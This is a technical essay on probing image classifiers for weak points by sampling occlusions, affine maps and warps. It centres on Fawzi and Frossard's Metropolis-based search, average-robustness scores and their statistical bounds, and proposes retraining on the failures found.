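# Finding weak points of image classifiers by searching occlusions and other nuisances, and retraining on what is found

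## Background: classifiers, nuisances and hidden errors

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "goldfinch", "truck" or the name of a person. Most modern classifiers are neural networks. Developers train them by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until the network labels a large set of example pictures correctly, rather than by writing rules for telling a goldfinch from a truck.

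Ordinary testing misses some of such a network's errors. The network may label a photograph correctly but mislabel it when a small black box covers part of it or when it is rotated by a few degrees, although a person would still easily recognise the subject. Researchers have written programs that search for such changes automatically. Fawzi and Frossard (2016) described an early one in *Measuring the effect of nuisance variables on classifiers*. They meant it to expose a classifier's weaknesses and hoped it would also help repair them.

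### Confidence and test accuracy

The last layer of a classifying network, the softmax layer, produces a number between 0 and 1 for each label on a fixed list. The numbers add up to 1, and people read them as probabilities. Given a photograph of the actor Daniel Craig, a face classifier might assign 0.90 to "Daniel Craig", 0.04 to another actor, and spread the rest over many other names. The label with the largest number is the prediction. The classifier's confidence in the correct label is the number assigned to that label, even if another label has a larger one. Confidence carries more information than the prediction. If a change to the photograph lowers confidence from 0.90 to 0.55, the prediction stays the same, but the classifier is much closer to an error, and a search program can use that information.

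Developers test a classifier on labelled images that they set aside before training. The share it labels correctly, called the test accuracy, is a fair estimate of its performance on new images from the same source, but a much weaker guide to its performance on images from elsewhere. As Fawzi and Frossard point out, a test set usually holds a restricted set of images that follow the same distribution as the training images, so changes that are common in the world may be missing from both.

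MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits for training and 10,000 for testing, shows how this happens. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *THE MNIST DATABASE*, explain that they centred each digit in both sets by placing its centre of mass in the middle of a 28 by 28 pixel image. A classifier can therefore score nearly 100% on MNIST without being tested on an off-centre digit. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested a network with 99.3% test accuracy on 25 small shifts of every test digit, none larger than three pixels along either axis. The network classified only 89.8% of the digits correctly under all 25 shifts.

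Three other datasets recur in this field. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour pictures of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as airplane, cat and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). For Small NORB, Huang and LeCun photographed 50 toys under 6 lighting conditions, from 9 elevations and 18 horizontal angles, and kept different toys for training and testing (*THE small NORB DATASET, V1.0*, 2005). ImageNet is a far larger collection of web photographs and the basis of an annual contest, described by Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). The 2010 contest set had 1,000 classes and roughly 1.3 million training pictures, according to *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012).

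### Nuisances, configurations and priors

A nuisance is a change to an image that should not alter its correct label. Common examples are occlusion (something covers part of the picture), rotation and a change of light. In the photograph of Daniel Craig, a program can lay a black box over any part of the image. If the box covers his cheek or tie, the correct label is still Daniel Craig. Four numbers define the box, two for the position of its upper left corner and two for its lower right corner. One setting of these numbers is a nuisance configuration, and all the configurations that a search may try make up the nuisance space. Fawzi and Frossard used three boxes at once in their experiment on faces, so each configuration had twelve numbers. A plain rotation needs only one number, the angle.

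Describing a change by a few numbers makes it searchable, but the number of possibilities can still be enormous. A picture of 200 by 200 pixels has room for about 400 million different boxes. A computer that classifies a thousand pictures per second would need nearly five days to try them all on one photograph. Trying every combination of three boxes is infeasible.

Many of those configurations are also of no interest. A box that hides the whole face will probably cause an error, but nobody would count that as a fault in the classifier. Fawzi and Frossard therefore use a prior, a probability distribution over the nuisance space that gives more weight to configurations considered likely or of interest. Their prior for boxes favours configurations that cover few pixels. Their average robustness score is the mean confidence over images and over configurations drawn from the prior. The investigator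 chooses the prior, partly by judging which errors matter, so two people with different priors can reach different conclusions about the same network.

A failing configuration is one under which the classifier no longer gives the correct label. A weak point is a region of the nuisance space, or a part of the picture, where failing configurations cluster.

### Random corruption, searched nuisances and optimised pixels

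Papers on robustness use similar words for rather different tests, and the results are not interchangeable.

In a random corruption test, the damage is chosen without regard to the particular classifier. A well-known example is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 types of damage, including snow, fog, motion blur and JPEG compression, to ImageNet pictures at five levels of severity, and they score a classifier by its average performance. Some occlusion tests work the same way. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (2025) measures how the accuracy of recent variants of CLIP, a type of model that learns from pictures paired with captions, declines as black bars, grids or a sliding cover hide parts of a vehicle. On the summary score for black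 bars, a model with 90 million parameters reached 60.1% and a related model with 320 million reached 81.1%, so occlusion remained a problem even for the larger model.

A searched nuisance is just as simple a change, such as a plain box or a small turn, but a program chooses its place, size or angle using the classifier's outputs. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to roughly a tenth of the picture's width. With one random setting per picture, which estimates performance under a typical change, the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92.6% to 60.9%. They then tried all 775 settings on a grid and counted a picture as correct only if the same network labelled it correctly under every one, and accuracy fell to 2.8%.

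With optimised pixels, the program sets the pixel values directly. It can change the whole picture too faintly for a person to notice, or it can compute an adversarial patch, a small, visible region whose pixel pattern is designed to mislead the classifier. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) photographed a banana on a table, and a standard network assigned 97% confidence to "banana". When they placed a printed sticker of a patch on the table and took another photograph, the network assigned 99% confidence to "toaster".

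People confuse black boxes with patches because both can cover exactly the same area. *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification for Binarized Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes uniform occlusion, where all covered pixels take one common value, from non-uniform occlusion, where each covered pixel can change independently. In a colour picture, a black box of 50 by 50 pixels is defined by four corner coordinates, while a patch of the same size also requires 7,500 pixel values.

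The pattern on a cover strongly affects how much harm it does. Brown and colleagues tried an ordinary picture of a toaster as a control, and it worked far less well than the computed patch. Even unoptimised patterns can do more harm than plain colour. In *OASIC* (2026), textured covers lowered accuracy far more than uniform grey ones. A network that withstands every plain box may therefore still fail when a real, textured object is in the way. But if a plain box causes an error, a phone or a lamp post might cause a similar one by accident, without an attacker computing a pattern.

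The standard defence against faint noise is pixel-noise adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as two nested problems:

$$\min_{w}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(w,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $w$ stands for the network's weights, $x$ for a picture with correct label $y$, and $\delta$ for a change to its pixels. The set $S$ contains the permitted changes, which alter no pixel's value by more than a small fixed amount. $L$ is the loss, which grows as the network's confidence in the correct label falls. The inner problem is to find the permitted change that most increases the loss for the current network, and the outer problem is to adjust the weights to reduce the loss on the changed pictures. Training alternates between the two. The method works to a degree. The CIFAR-10 network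 of Mądry and colleagues kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), warns that such training takes a lot of computation and usually lowers accuracy on clean pictures.

Training a network to resist noise does little to protect it against nuisances. When Engstrom and colleagues tested noise-trained networks on their grid of rotations and shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 6.0%, only slightly better than the ordinary network's 2.8%. On MNIST, the noise-trained network did much worse than the ordinary one, with 1.2% accuracy compared with 26.0%.

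### Queries and gradients

How a program can search depends on how much access it has to the classifier. With the network's weights, it can compute a gradient, which measures for every pixel how the loss would change if that pixel became slightly brighter or darker. The gradient therefore shows how to change the image to raise or lower the loss. Security researchers call it white-box access when an attacker has full knowledge of the system.

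Someone without access to a classifier's weights can only submit images and read the outputs. Each run of the classifier on an altered image is a query. Some services return confidences, which NIST's "score-based" attacks use, while others return only the top label, which is all that "decision-based" attacks need. Queries take time and may cost money, so the number of queries is the usual measure of search effort. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks, which use no inside knowledge of the model, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

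Gradients are a great advantage when searching for faint pixel noise that causes errors, but not when searching for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues made rotations and shifts differentiable, so that they could compute how the loss varies with the angle and the shift, and ran a gradient search for 200 steps on each picture. They compared this with trying ten random settings and keeping the worst. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks after each kind of search.

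| Dataset | Unaltered | One random setting | Gradient search | Worst of ten random settings | Full grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.3% | 94.2% | 79.8% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 62.7% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 63.1% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

Ten random tries found more errors than 200 gradient steps on all three datasets. Plots of the loss against shift and angle suggest a reason. They have many low peaks and, on MNIST, large flat regions, so a search that only climbs soon gets stuck. Gradient search is also difficult when the occlusion is a black rectangle, because its corners sit on whole pixels and moving an edge changes the image in jumps. The 2016 method of Fawzi and Frossard avoids gradients by using the Metropolis algorithm, a random walk that needs only the prior and the classifier's confidence on each query.

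### From the nearest failure to the whole region

To the knowledge of Engstrom and colleagues, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, were the first to observe that small turns and shifts can mislead neural networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their aim was to measure how far one must transform a picture before its label changes:

$$\Delta(I;f)=\min_{\tau}\frac{d(e,\tau)}{\lVert I\rVert}\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(I_\tau)\neq f(I)$$

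In this formula, $I$ is the picture, $f$ the classifier, $\tau$ a geometric transformation, $I_\tau$ the transformed picture, and $e$ the transformation that leaves the picture unchanged. Dividing by $\lVert I\rVert$, the overall magnitude of the picture's pixel values, makes scores comparable between pictures. A higher score means the label is harder to change.

Fawzi and Frossard measure the distance $d$ between two pictures by adding up the small differences along the shortest path of gradually transformed pictures. Comparing the two pictures directly, pixel by pixel, does not work, because once a digit has moved clear of its old position, moving it further or turning it as well adds nothing to the difference. Their program starts from the untouched picture, works outwards over a grid of transformations in order of distance, and stops at the first one that changes the label.

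The scores confirmed that test accuracy misses some differences between classifiers. On MNIST, a convolutional network (the standard design for images at the time) and a rival method, the scattering transform, had test errors of 0.7% and 0.8% but scored 1.7 and 2.1 for shifts. On CIFAR-10, adding a third layer to a network cut its error only from 25.0% to 22.7% but raised its score strongly. Even then, for pictures with average scores or below, a person could hardly tell the transformed version from the original. *Geometric robustness of deep networks* (2017) later used the same measure of the smallest harmful transformation.

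Manitest finds only the nearest failure for each image. It handles only geometric transformations, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of parameters, which limited it to about six in practice. It therefore can't search over three occluding boxes, which have twelve coordinates. In the 2016 paper, Fawzi and Frossard sampled from the whole region of failing configurations, weighted by the prior, and could use any nuisance that could be described by numbers. Relatively small boxes made a face-recognition network label Daniel Craig as the actress Anna Gunn.

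In the paper's closing sentence, the authors suggest that the samples that reveal weak points "can potentially be used to re-train the classifier", but they did not try it. Their earlier work gave some reason for optimism. When Fawzi and Frossard added randomly transformed digits to the training set of a support vector machine, an older type of classifier, its Manitest score rose by around 50% and overtook that of a convolutional network trained without such additions. However, Hendrycks and Dietterich cite 2016 work by Vasiljevic and colleagues, who found that further training on one type of blur was not enough to make a network robust to other blurs. Retraining on black boxes might similarly help against black boxes but do little against other nuisances.

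## Describing nuisances by numbers and measuring average robustness

Fawzi and Frossard tried their method on three nuisances: affine maps of handwritten digits, smooth warps of ImageNet photographs, and black boxes over faces. For each one, they had to decide which numbers describe the change and what prior to put over those numbers. Later researchers did the same for pose, lighting and whole generated scenes. These decisions strongly affect average robustness because it is an average over the prior. The same network can score 0.90 under one prior and 0.30 under another.

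### Affine maps of digits

An affine map moves every point of a picture by the same two equations:

$$u' = a\,u + b\,v + c, \qquad v' = d\,u + e\,v + f$$

Here $(u,v)$ is the old position of a point and $(u',v')$ is the new one. The six numbers $a$ to $f$ can describe any combination of shifts, rotations, changes of size and slanting. The setting $\theta_0$, in which $a$ and $e$ are 1 and the rest are 0, leaves the picture unchanged.

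The prior is a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on $\theta_0$, so small changes are more likely than large ones. But "small" needs a definition that works for all six numbers at once. Raising $c$ by 0.1 moves a digit by a tenth of a pixel, which nobody would notice, while raising $a$ by 0.1 makes the digit 10% wider. Fawzi and Frossard therefore measure the size of a change by its effect on the picture's appearance:

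$$p(\theta\,|\,x) \propto \exp\!\big(-\alpha\,(\theta-\theta_0)^{T} G\,(\theta-\theta_0)\big)$$

The matrix $G$ is computed from the picture $x$. The product $(\theta-\theta_0)^T G\,(\theta-\theta_0)$ approximates the squared distance between the original and the transformed picture, with the same kind of distance Fawzi and Frossard had used a year earlier in Manitest. A lower $\alpha$ allows larger changes, and they used values of 100, 50 and 10 for mild, medium and severe transformations. Typical distances scale with $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, so the severe transformations are about 3.2 times as large as the mild ones.

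The prior depends on the picture because $G$ does. A circular image looks the same after a rotation, so the prior allows it to rotate freely, but the prior restricts the rotation of a 7. This dependence matters for the sampling theorem below.

### Smooth warps of photographs

For ImageNet, the program divides a photograph into cells and applies a different affine map to each. Fawzi and Frossard describe the whole warp by motion vectors at regularly spaced control points. Each vector has a horizontal and a vertical component, so $L$ control points need $2L$ numbers. For example, a 5 by 5 grid would need 50.

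The prior is again a Gaussian, here centred on zero motion. The motions of two points are less correlated the farther apart the points are, so neighbouring points tend to move together and the photograph bends smoothly. Unlike the prior for digits, this one is the same for every picture. Fawzi and Frossard do not report the number of control points or the typical size of the motions, so it is hard to judge from the paper how demanding the test was.

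### Black boxes, and a prior that hardly penalises area

With $b$ boxes, a configuration has $4b$ numbers, and the program sets every pixel under a box to zero. In the experiment on faces, Fawzi and Frossard used $b = 3$ and this prior:

$$p(\theta) \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{O}{\sigma^2}\right), \qquad \sigma = 2000$$

$O$ is the number of covered pixels. The stated purpose is to penalise the total covered area, but with the printed value the penalty almost disappears. The prior falls to about 37% of its starting value only when the boxes cover 2,000 squared, or 4 million, pixels. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual input size for this family of networks, has only 50,176, so covering it entirely lowers the prior by just 1.2%.

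A simple fix is to set $\sigma^2$ to 2,000, which makes $\sigma$ about 45. The table compares the weight of a configuration, relative to one that covers nothing, under the two values.

| Covered area | Weight with σ = 2000, as printed | Weight with σ² = 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| One box of 50 by 50 pixels (5%) | 0.999 | 0.29 |
| 20% of the picture | 0.997 | 0.007 |
| Half the picture | 0.994 | 0.000004 |
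| The whole picture | 0.988 | about 10⁻¹¹ |

Perhaps 2,000 was meant to be $\sigma^2$, or perhaps the program used a different formula. Nothing in the paper settles it, so I wouldn't put my guess in a formula, but the published examples offer a hint.

Three boxes with corners placed uniformly at random cover about 28% of a picture on average, and the search gives extra weight to boxes that cause errors, which tend to be larger. But Fawzi and Frossard describe the boxes that misled the face classifier as relatively small, so they probably used a stronger penalty than the one printed in their paper.

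A later replication does not resolve the question. In *PatchAttack*, Yang, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020) ran the 2016 search on four ImageNet networks with three grey boxes, keeping the best of 10,000 samples for each picture. The boxes covered between 17% and 20% of the picture on average, and about 70% when the search had to produce a particular wrong label. Such large areas are expected with a weak penalty, but the paper does not report the $\sigma$ used. The same term, area divided by $\sigma^2$, appears in the reward for the paper's own search method, also without a value for $\sigma$.

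The problem affects only the search for failing boxes. Fawzi and Frossard report no average robustness for occlusion, so neither of their score tables depends on this prior.

### From one picture to a score for the classifier

For a picture $x$ with correct label $\ell(x)$, Fawzi and Frossard define average robustness as the mean confidence in that label over configurations from the prior:

$$\mu(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta|x)}\big[\,p_{\text{cl}}(\ell(x)\,|\,T_\theta x)\,\big]$$

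$T_\theta x$ is the picture $x$ after the change $\theta$, and $p_{\text{cl}}$ is the classifier's confidence. Averaging $\mu(x)$ over pictures from the data gives a score for the whole classifier, $\rho = \mathbb{E}_x[\mu(x)]$. Both $\mu(x)$ and $\rho$ lie between 0 and 1.

Computing $\rho$ exactly would require every possible picture and every configuration. Fawzi and Frossard use a Monte Carlo estimate instead, which is an average over random draws. They take $M$ pictures, draw $N$ configurations for each, and average the confidence over all the altered pictures:

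$$\hat\rho = \frac{1}{MN}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{\text{cl}}\big(\ell(x_j)\,|\,T_{\theta_{j,i}}x_j\big)$$

For digits, $M$ and $N$ were both 1,000, so each score took a million queries. The ImageNet tests used 200 photographs with 100 warps each, or 20,000 queries per network.

The result is an average confidence in the correct label, which can differ from accuracy. A network that labels every altered picture correctly with confidence 0.6 scores 0.60. A network that has confidence 1 in the correct label on 60% of the altered pictures and 0 on the rest gets the same score, although it mislabels the other 40%. Recent work usually counts correct labels instead. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines "probabilistic robustness" as the probability that the label stays correct under a random change, and compares 229 trained models on it. It uses random pixel noise within a fixed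 limit rather than boxes or rotations, but the averaging works the same way.

Counting errors misses any drop in confidence too small to change a correct label to a wrong one, while averaging confidence does not separate less confident correct predictions from wrong ones. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) report both the share of pictures whose label changes and the average change in confidence. They use the change in confidence to check that the label changes are not merely due to near-ties between two labels.

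### What the scores were

Fawzi and Frossard trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, CNN-1 with one hidden layer and CNN-2 with two, and tried three common additions. Dropout switches off a random half of the units in one layer at each training step. For data augmentation, they shifted 10% of the training digits by a small random amount. A spatial transformer is a small extra network that takes the picture as input, outputs the six numbers of an affine map and applies that map before classification, so it can learn to straighten a tilted digit.

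The table gives two figures in each cell, the first for CNN-1 and the second for CNN-2.

| Version | Test error | Mild (α = 100) | Medium (α = 50) | Severe (α = 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.26% / 1.16% | 0.90 / 0.94 | 0.76 / 0.83 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| + dropout | 0.88% / 0.68% | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.77 / 0.82 | 0.31 / 0.37 |
| + augmentation | 1.04% / 1.09% | 0.93 / 0.94 | 0.85 / 0.87 | 0.44 / 0.48 |
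| + spatial transformer | 0.93% / 0.79% | 0.96 / 0.96 | 0.90 / 0.90 | 0.52 / 0.53 |

Dropout cut the test error by 30% to 40% but left robustness almost unchanged. Augmentation and the spatial transformer raised robustness, especially under severe transformations. Test error is therefore a poor guide to which networks are more robust. CNN-2 with dropout had the lowest error of the eight networks, 0.68%, but its robustness under medium transformations was 0.82, lower than that of CNN-1 with augmentation, which had an error of 1.04%. Augmentation helped this much even though it consisted only of shifts and the test included rotation, slanting and changes of size.

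The rows appear to be cumulative, so that "+ augmentation" means dropout and augmentation together. Fawzi and Frossard write that augmentation lowered test accuracy, which is true only in comparison with the dropout row. Compared with the plain networks, the error fell from 1.26% to 1.04% for CNN-1 and from 1.16% to 1.09% for CNN-2. The choice of baseline matters little for robustness, since dropout had almost no effect on it. Under severe transformations, augmentation raised CNN-1's score by 0.13 over the dropout row and by 0.14 over the plain network.

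On ImageNet they tested four networks that other groups had already trained. VGG-CNN-S, the shallowest, scored 0.62. VGG-16 and VGG-19, which have 16 and 19 layers, both scored 0.68, and GoogLeNet scored 0.67.

Fawzi and Frossard stress that even these leading networks stayed below 0.70 under fairly small warps. They do not report the mean confidence on the same photographs without a warp, so the result may be less bad than it sounds. ImageNet is hard even without warps, and the ResNet-50 that Engstrom and colleagues tested labelled only 76.0% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. Photographs that the networks would have got wrong anyway must account for part of the shortfall in the 2016 scores, but without a baseline nobody can tell how much.

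### How many pictures the estimate needs

Fawzi and Frossard support their estimate with a theorem, which they prove in a supplement to the paper. It has two versions. One counts pictures. The estimate is within $t$ of the true score, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

$$M \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2t^2}$$

The other version replaces $M$ with the total number of queries, $NM$, and applies when the prior is the same for every picture. With 100 pictures and 100 configurations each, the version that counts pictures guarantees an error of at most 0.136 at 95% confidence, while the version that counts queries guarantees at most 0.014. In the paper, Fawzi and Frossard conclude that $N$ and $M$ of around 100 are enough for very accurate estimates. Their separate extended abstract gives only the version that counts queries.

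The picture count is sound, provided that the program draws fresh configurations for each picture. It follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent numbers between 0 and 1 can stray from its expected value. Each picture contributes one such number, its mean confidence over $N$ configurations. At 95% confidence, the error is at most 0.043 for the 1,000 digits and 0.096 for the 200 photographs. The formula does not depend on the number of parameters in the nuisance, which is an advantage over Manitest, whose computation grows exponentially with that number.

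The query count is wrong for this estimator because the proof treats all $NM$ confidences as independent. The $N$ confidences for one picture are dependent, since they all tend to be low if the picture is hard.

Suppose a classifier is fully confident of the correct label on half of all pictures and gives it no confidence on the other half, whatever the nuisance. Its true average robustness is 0.5. An estimate from one picture ($M = 1$) and a million configurations will be either 0 or 1, so it will always be off by 0.5. An error bound calculated from the number of queries would wrongly put the estimate within 0.0014 of the truth with 95% probability.

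Splitting the variance of the estimate shows what more configurations can achieve:

$$\text{Var}(\hat\rho) = \frac{1}{M}\left(V_{\text{between}} + \frac{V_{\text{within}}}{N}\right)$$

$V_{\text{between}}$ measures how much average robustness differs from picture to picture, and $V_{\text{within}}$ measures how much confidence varies between configurations of the same picture. Raising $N$ shrinks only the second term. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same split for tests of language models, with questions in place of pictures and repeated answers in place of configurations. Miller warns against pooling all the answers as if they were independent, which can make the standard error too small. In a reading test where many questions share a passage, the correct standard error was 1.34 points, while the calculation that assumed independence gave 0.44.

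So someone with a fixed number of queries should spread them over as many pictures as possible. If Fawzi and Frossard had used their 20,000 ImageNet queries on 20,000 different photographs with one warp each, they could have guaranteed an error below 0.01 instead of 0.096.

This advice holds for the overall score. Estimating $\mu(x)$ for a particular picture still requires many configurations of it, which takes a lot of computation. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) cites a related method that estimates such probabilities from 100,000 random samples, and proposes analytical formulas to avoid the sampling.

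### Does depth help?

Fawzi and Frossard conclude from both tables that deeper networks are more robust to nuisances. Fawzi's doctoral thesis, *Robust image classification* (2016), also reports a gain from depth. The gaps between networks are small, so the weaker guarantee puts this conclusion in some doubt.

On digits, the plain CNN-2 scored higher than the plain CNN-1 by 0.04, 0.07 and 0.06 at the three severities. These gaps are too small to establish that CNN-2 is more robust on average. The difference between two scores can range from −1 to 1, so with 1,000 digits Hoeffding's inequality guarantees the average difference only to within 0.086, even if both networks were tested on the same digits.

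But Hoeffding's inequality covers the worst case, and an ordinary margin of error is narrower. A quantity between 0 and 1 cannot have a larger variance than a yes-or-no outcome with the same mean, so the 95% margins for the three gaps are at most about 0.024, 0.035 and 0.041, even with different digits for each network. All three gaps are larger than their margins, so chance in the choice of digits is unlikely to explain them.

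The ImageNet result is less certain. The gap between VGG-CNN-S and VGG-16 is 0.06, and the same calculation for 200 photographs gives a margin of up to 0.093. If both networks were tested on the same photographs, taking the difference for each photograph and then averaging would shrink the margin to the extent that the two networks' scores are correlated across photographs. Miller recommends this for any comparison on shared test items. For illustration, if average robustness is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across photographs and the two networks' values have a correlation of 0.5, the margin is about 0.04 and the gap of 0.06 is probably real. Checking this would require the scores for individual photographs, which Fawzi and Frossard do not publish. The difference of 0.01 between GoogLeNet and the two deeper VGG networks is too small to show whether GoogLeNet is more or less robust.

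Even a real gap between two networks may have a cause other than depth. The MNIST table has one trained network for each version, and networks of the same design can differ. Azulay and Weiss placed shrunken ImageNet pictures on a black background and moved them by one pixel. ResNet-50 networks from two software packages changed their labels for 20% and 29% of the pictures. For VGG-16, the figures were 18% and 11%. In the MNIST table, the advantage of CNN-2 also disappears when both networks have a spatial transformer. They tie at 0.96 and 0.90, and differ by 0.01 under severe transformations. On ImageNet, VGG-CNN-S may be less confident even on unaltered photographs.

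*Geometric robustness of deep networks* avoids the missing-baseline problem by counting any change of label, whether or not the original label was correct. In its test on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, deeper networks were harder to mislead within both the VGG and ResNet families. The pattern did not hold across the two families, as ResNet-18 was easier to mislead than the shallower VGG-16.

For very small shifts, depth can even hurt. Azulay and Weiss fitted separate classifiers to the outputs of various layers in trained networks. With early layers, a one-pixel shift changed the label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with deeper layers. They attribute this to subsampling, in which a network keeps only about every second position of its internal grid to reduce computation. After many such steps, a one-pixel shift can determine whether a feature falls on a position that the network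 keeps or one that it discards. Depth seems to help within a family of similar designs, but it doesn't replace testing a given network against the nuisance in question.

### How a high average can hide easy failures

CNN-2 with every addition scored 0.96 under mild transformations, tied for the best result in the table. When Fawzi and Frossard searched for its failures, they still found fairly small transformations that made it classify a 2 as a 7, an 8 or a 3, although a person could easily identify the digit.

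A network with an average of 0.96 can still make many such errors. Suppose that, for every digit, the network has full confidence in the correct label under 96% of configurations and none under the other 4%. Someone who tries ten random configurations on one digit then has a 34% chance of finding an error, which rises to 87% with fifty configurations.

The grid tests by Engstrom and colleagues show the same thing on real networks. Their standard MNIST network had 94.2% accuracy after one random rotation and shift, which means it failed at an average of roughly 45 of the 775 settings per digit. Only 26.0% of digits were classified correctly at every setting. Most pictures had only a few failing settings, but a significant minority were misclassified at a fifth or more of them. On ImageNet, the failing angles for a single photograph were scattered rather than continuous, so a spot check at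 a few angles can easily miss them.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many applications need only keep the risk of failure below an acceptable level. If boxes and rotations occur by accident, about as often as the prior assumes, average robustness is a reasonable description of what users will experience. But it describes poorly what an attacker can do, since an attacker needs only one failing configuration and can choose it. Improving the average also doesn't reliably improve the worst case. In most of their comparisons, Zhang and colleagues found that training against worst-case pixel noise also improved performance under random noise, but the reverse did not hold.

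Some measures fall between the average and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) aims for robustness to most changes instead of all of them, and its method uses the average loss over the worst share of random draws. The same kind of average can be applied to confidence. A network with confidence 1 on 95% of configurations and 0.2 on the remaining 5% has an average robustness of 0.96, but its average over the worst 5% is 0.20. The second number reveals the weakness, but a developer still needs to know which configurations are in that 5% to repair it.

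## Sampling failing configurations with a random walk

Drawing at random from the prior finds failing configurations slowly when the network is good. Fawzi and Frossard instead use the Metropolis algorithm to draw from a distribution that favours failing configurations. Nicholas Metropolis and four colleagues published the algorithm in 1953 for calculations in physics.

### The target distribution

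The miss probability $m(\theta)$ is one minus the classifier's confidence in the correct label under configuration $\theta$. Fawzi and Frossard multiply it by the prior to get the distribution they want to sample:

$$\pi(\theta) = \frac{m(\theta)\,p(\theta\,|\,x)}{Z}, \qquad m(\theta) = 1 - p_{\text{cl}}(\ell(x)\,|\,T_\theta x)$$

A configuration gets a high weight only if it is likely under the prior and leaves the classifier with little confidence in the correct label. A box over the whole face has a miss probability near 1, but a prior that strongly penalises area gives it almost no weight. A small box over the collar is likely under such a prior, but it hardly lowers confidence, so its weight is low.

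The formula comes from Bayes' rule. If the classifier picked its label at random, in proportion to its confidences, $\pi$ would be the probability of each configuration given that the label was wrong. Real classifiers return the label with the highest confidence, so $\pi$ also assigns probability to many configurations under which the prediction is still right. For example, a confidence of 0.60 in the correct label means a miss probability of 0.40, although the classifier returns the correct label. Fawzi and Frossard discard such samples afterwards.

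The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is the mean miss probability under the prior, which equals $1-\mu(x)$, where $\mu(x)$ is the average robustness for that picture. A simple but wasteful way to sample from $\pi$ is to draw configurations from the prior and keep each one with probability $m(\theta)$. This keeps a share $Z$ of the draws, which is 1 in 25 for a picture with an average robustness of 0.96 and 1 in 10,000 for a picture with 0.9999.

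### How the walk moves

The Metropolis algorithm changes one configuration little by little:

1. Start from a random configuration $\theta$ and query the classifier.
2. Add a small random amount to every number in $\theta$ to get a candidate $\theta'$.
3. Query the classifier on the candidate and compute the ratio of the two weights, $r = \pi(\theta')/\pi(\theta)$.
4. If $r$ is 1 or more, move to the candidate. Otherwise, move with probability $r$ and stay put with probability $1-r$.
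5. Record the current configuration, even if it is the same as before, and go back to step 2.

The program can compute $r$ without knowing $Z$, because $Z$ divides both weights and cancels:

$$r = \frac{m(\theta')\,p(\theta'|x)/Z}{m(\theta)\,p(\theta|x)/Z} = \frac{m(\theta')\,p(\theta'|x)}{m(\theta)\,p(\theta|x)}$$

Any constant in the prior cancels in the same way, so it is enough to know the prior up to a constant, as in the formula for boxes. The full algorithm in the 2016 paper has another factor that corrects for proposals favouring one direction. Fawzi and Frossard draw their steps from a Gaussian centred on the current configuration, so a step from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ is as likely as the reverse step, and this factor cancels too.

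Suppose a box covers part of a man's cheek and the classifier identifies him with 0.95 confidence. The program proposes moving the box a few pixels closer to the nose, keeping its area the same, and confidence there is 0.60. The prior depends only on area, so it is the same for both positions. The miss probability rises from 0.05 to 0.40, which gives a ratio of 8, so the program accepts the move. If it later proposes the reverse move, the ratio is 1/8, and it accepts with that probability.

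In the long run, this rule makes the walk spend time at each configuration in proportion to its weight. If the walk always accepts the move from cheek to nose but accepts the return only one time in eight, moves in the two directions balance when it spends eight times as long at the nose, which is the ratio of the two weights. The same argument holds for every pair of configurations. Accepting some moves to a lower weight also lets the walk leave a small peak, where a search that accepted only improvements would stop.

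Each step costs one query, since the program already has the confidence for its current configuration.

### Faces, digits and photographs

Fawzi and Frossard applied the walk to VGG-Face, a face-recognition network that Parkhi, Vedaldi and Zisserman had published in 2015. The program took 1,000 steps, each time adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 to every corner coordinate of the three boxes. Fawzi and Frossard kept only the samples that changed the label and printed three of these, chosen at random, for each face.

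The network made gross errors, mistaking Daniel Craig for Anna Gunn and the Indian actor Aamir Khan for the American comedian Craig Robinson. Fawzi and Frossard warn that intruders could exploit such errors to pass as somebody else. Their search looks only for low confidence in the right name, so it does not target a particular wrong one. To look for boxes that make the network mistake one person for a chosen other, the program would have to replace the miss probability with the confidence in the other person's name.

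In many of the samples, a fairly small box over the nose changed the label. Fawzi and Frossard infer that the nose is an important feature for this network. They may be right, but they give no counts, and the nose usually lies near the middle of a face photograph, where boxes land most often. If the corners of three boxes fall uniformly at random, at least one box covers the centre of the picture 58% of the time, compared with 28% for an average point. Comparing how often boxes cover the nose in the failing samples and in draws from the prior would give stronger evidence.

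The transformed digits that CNN-2 misclassified varied widely, even when they came from the same original. Fawzi and Frossard took this as a sign that the network had several different flaws.

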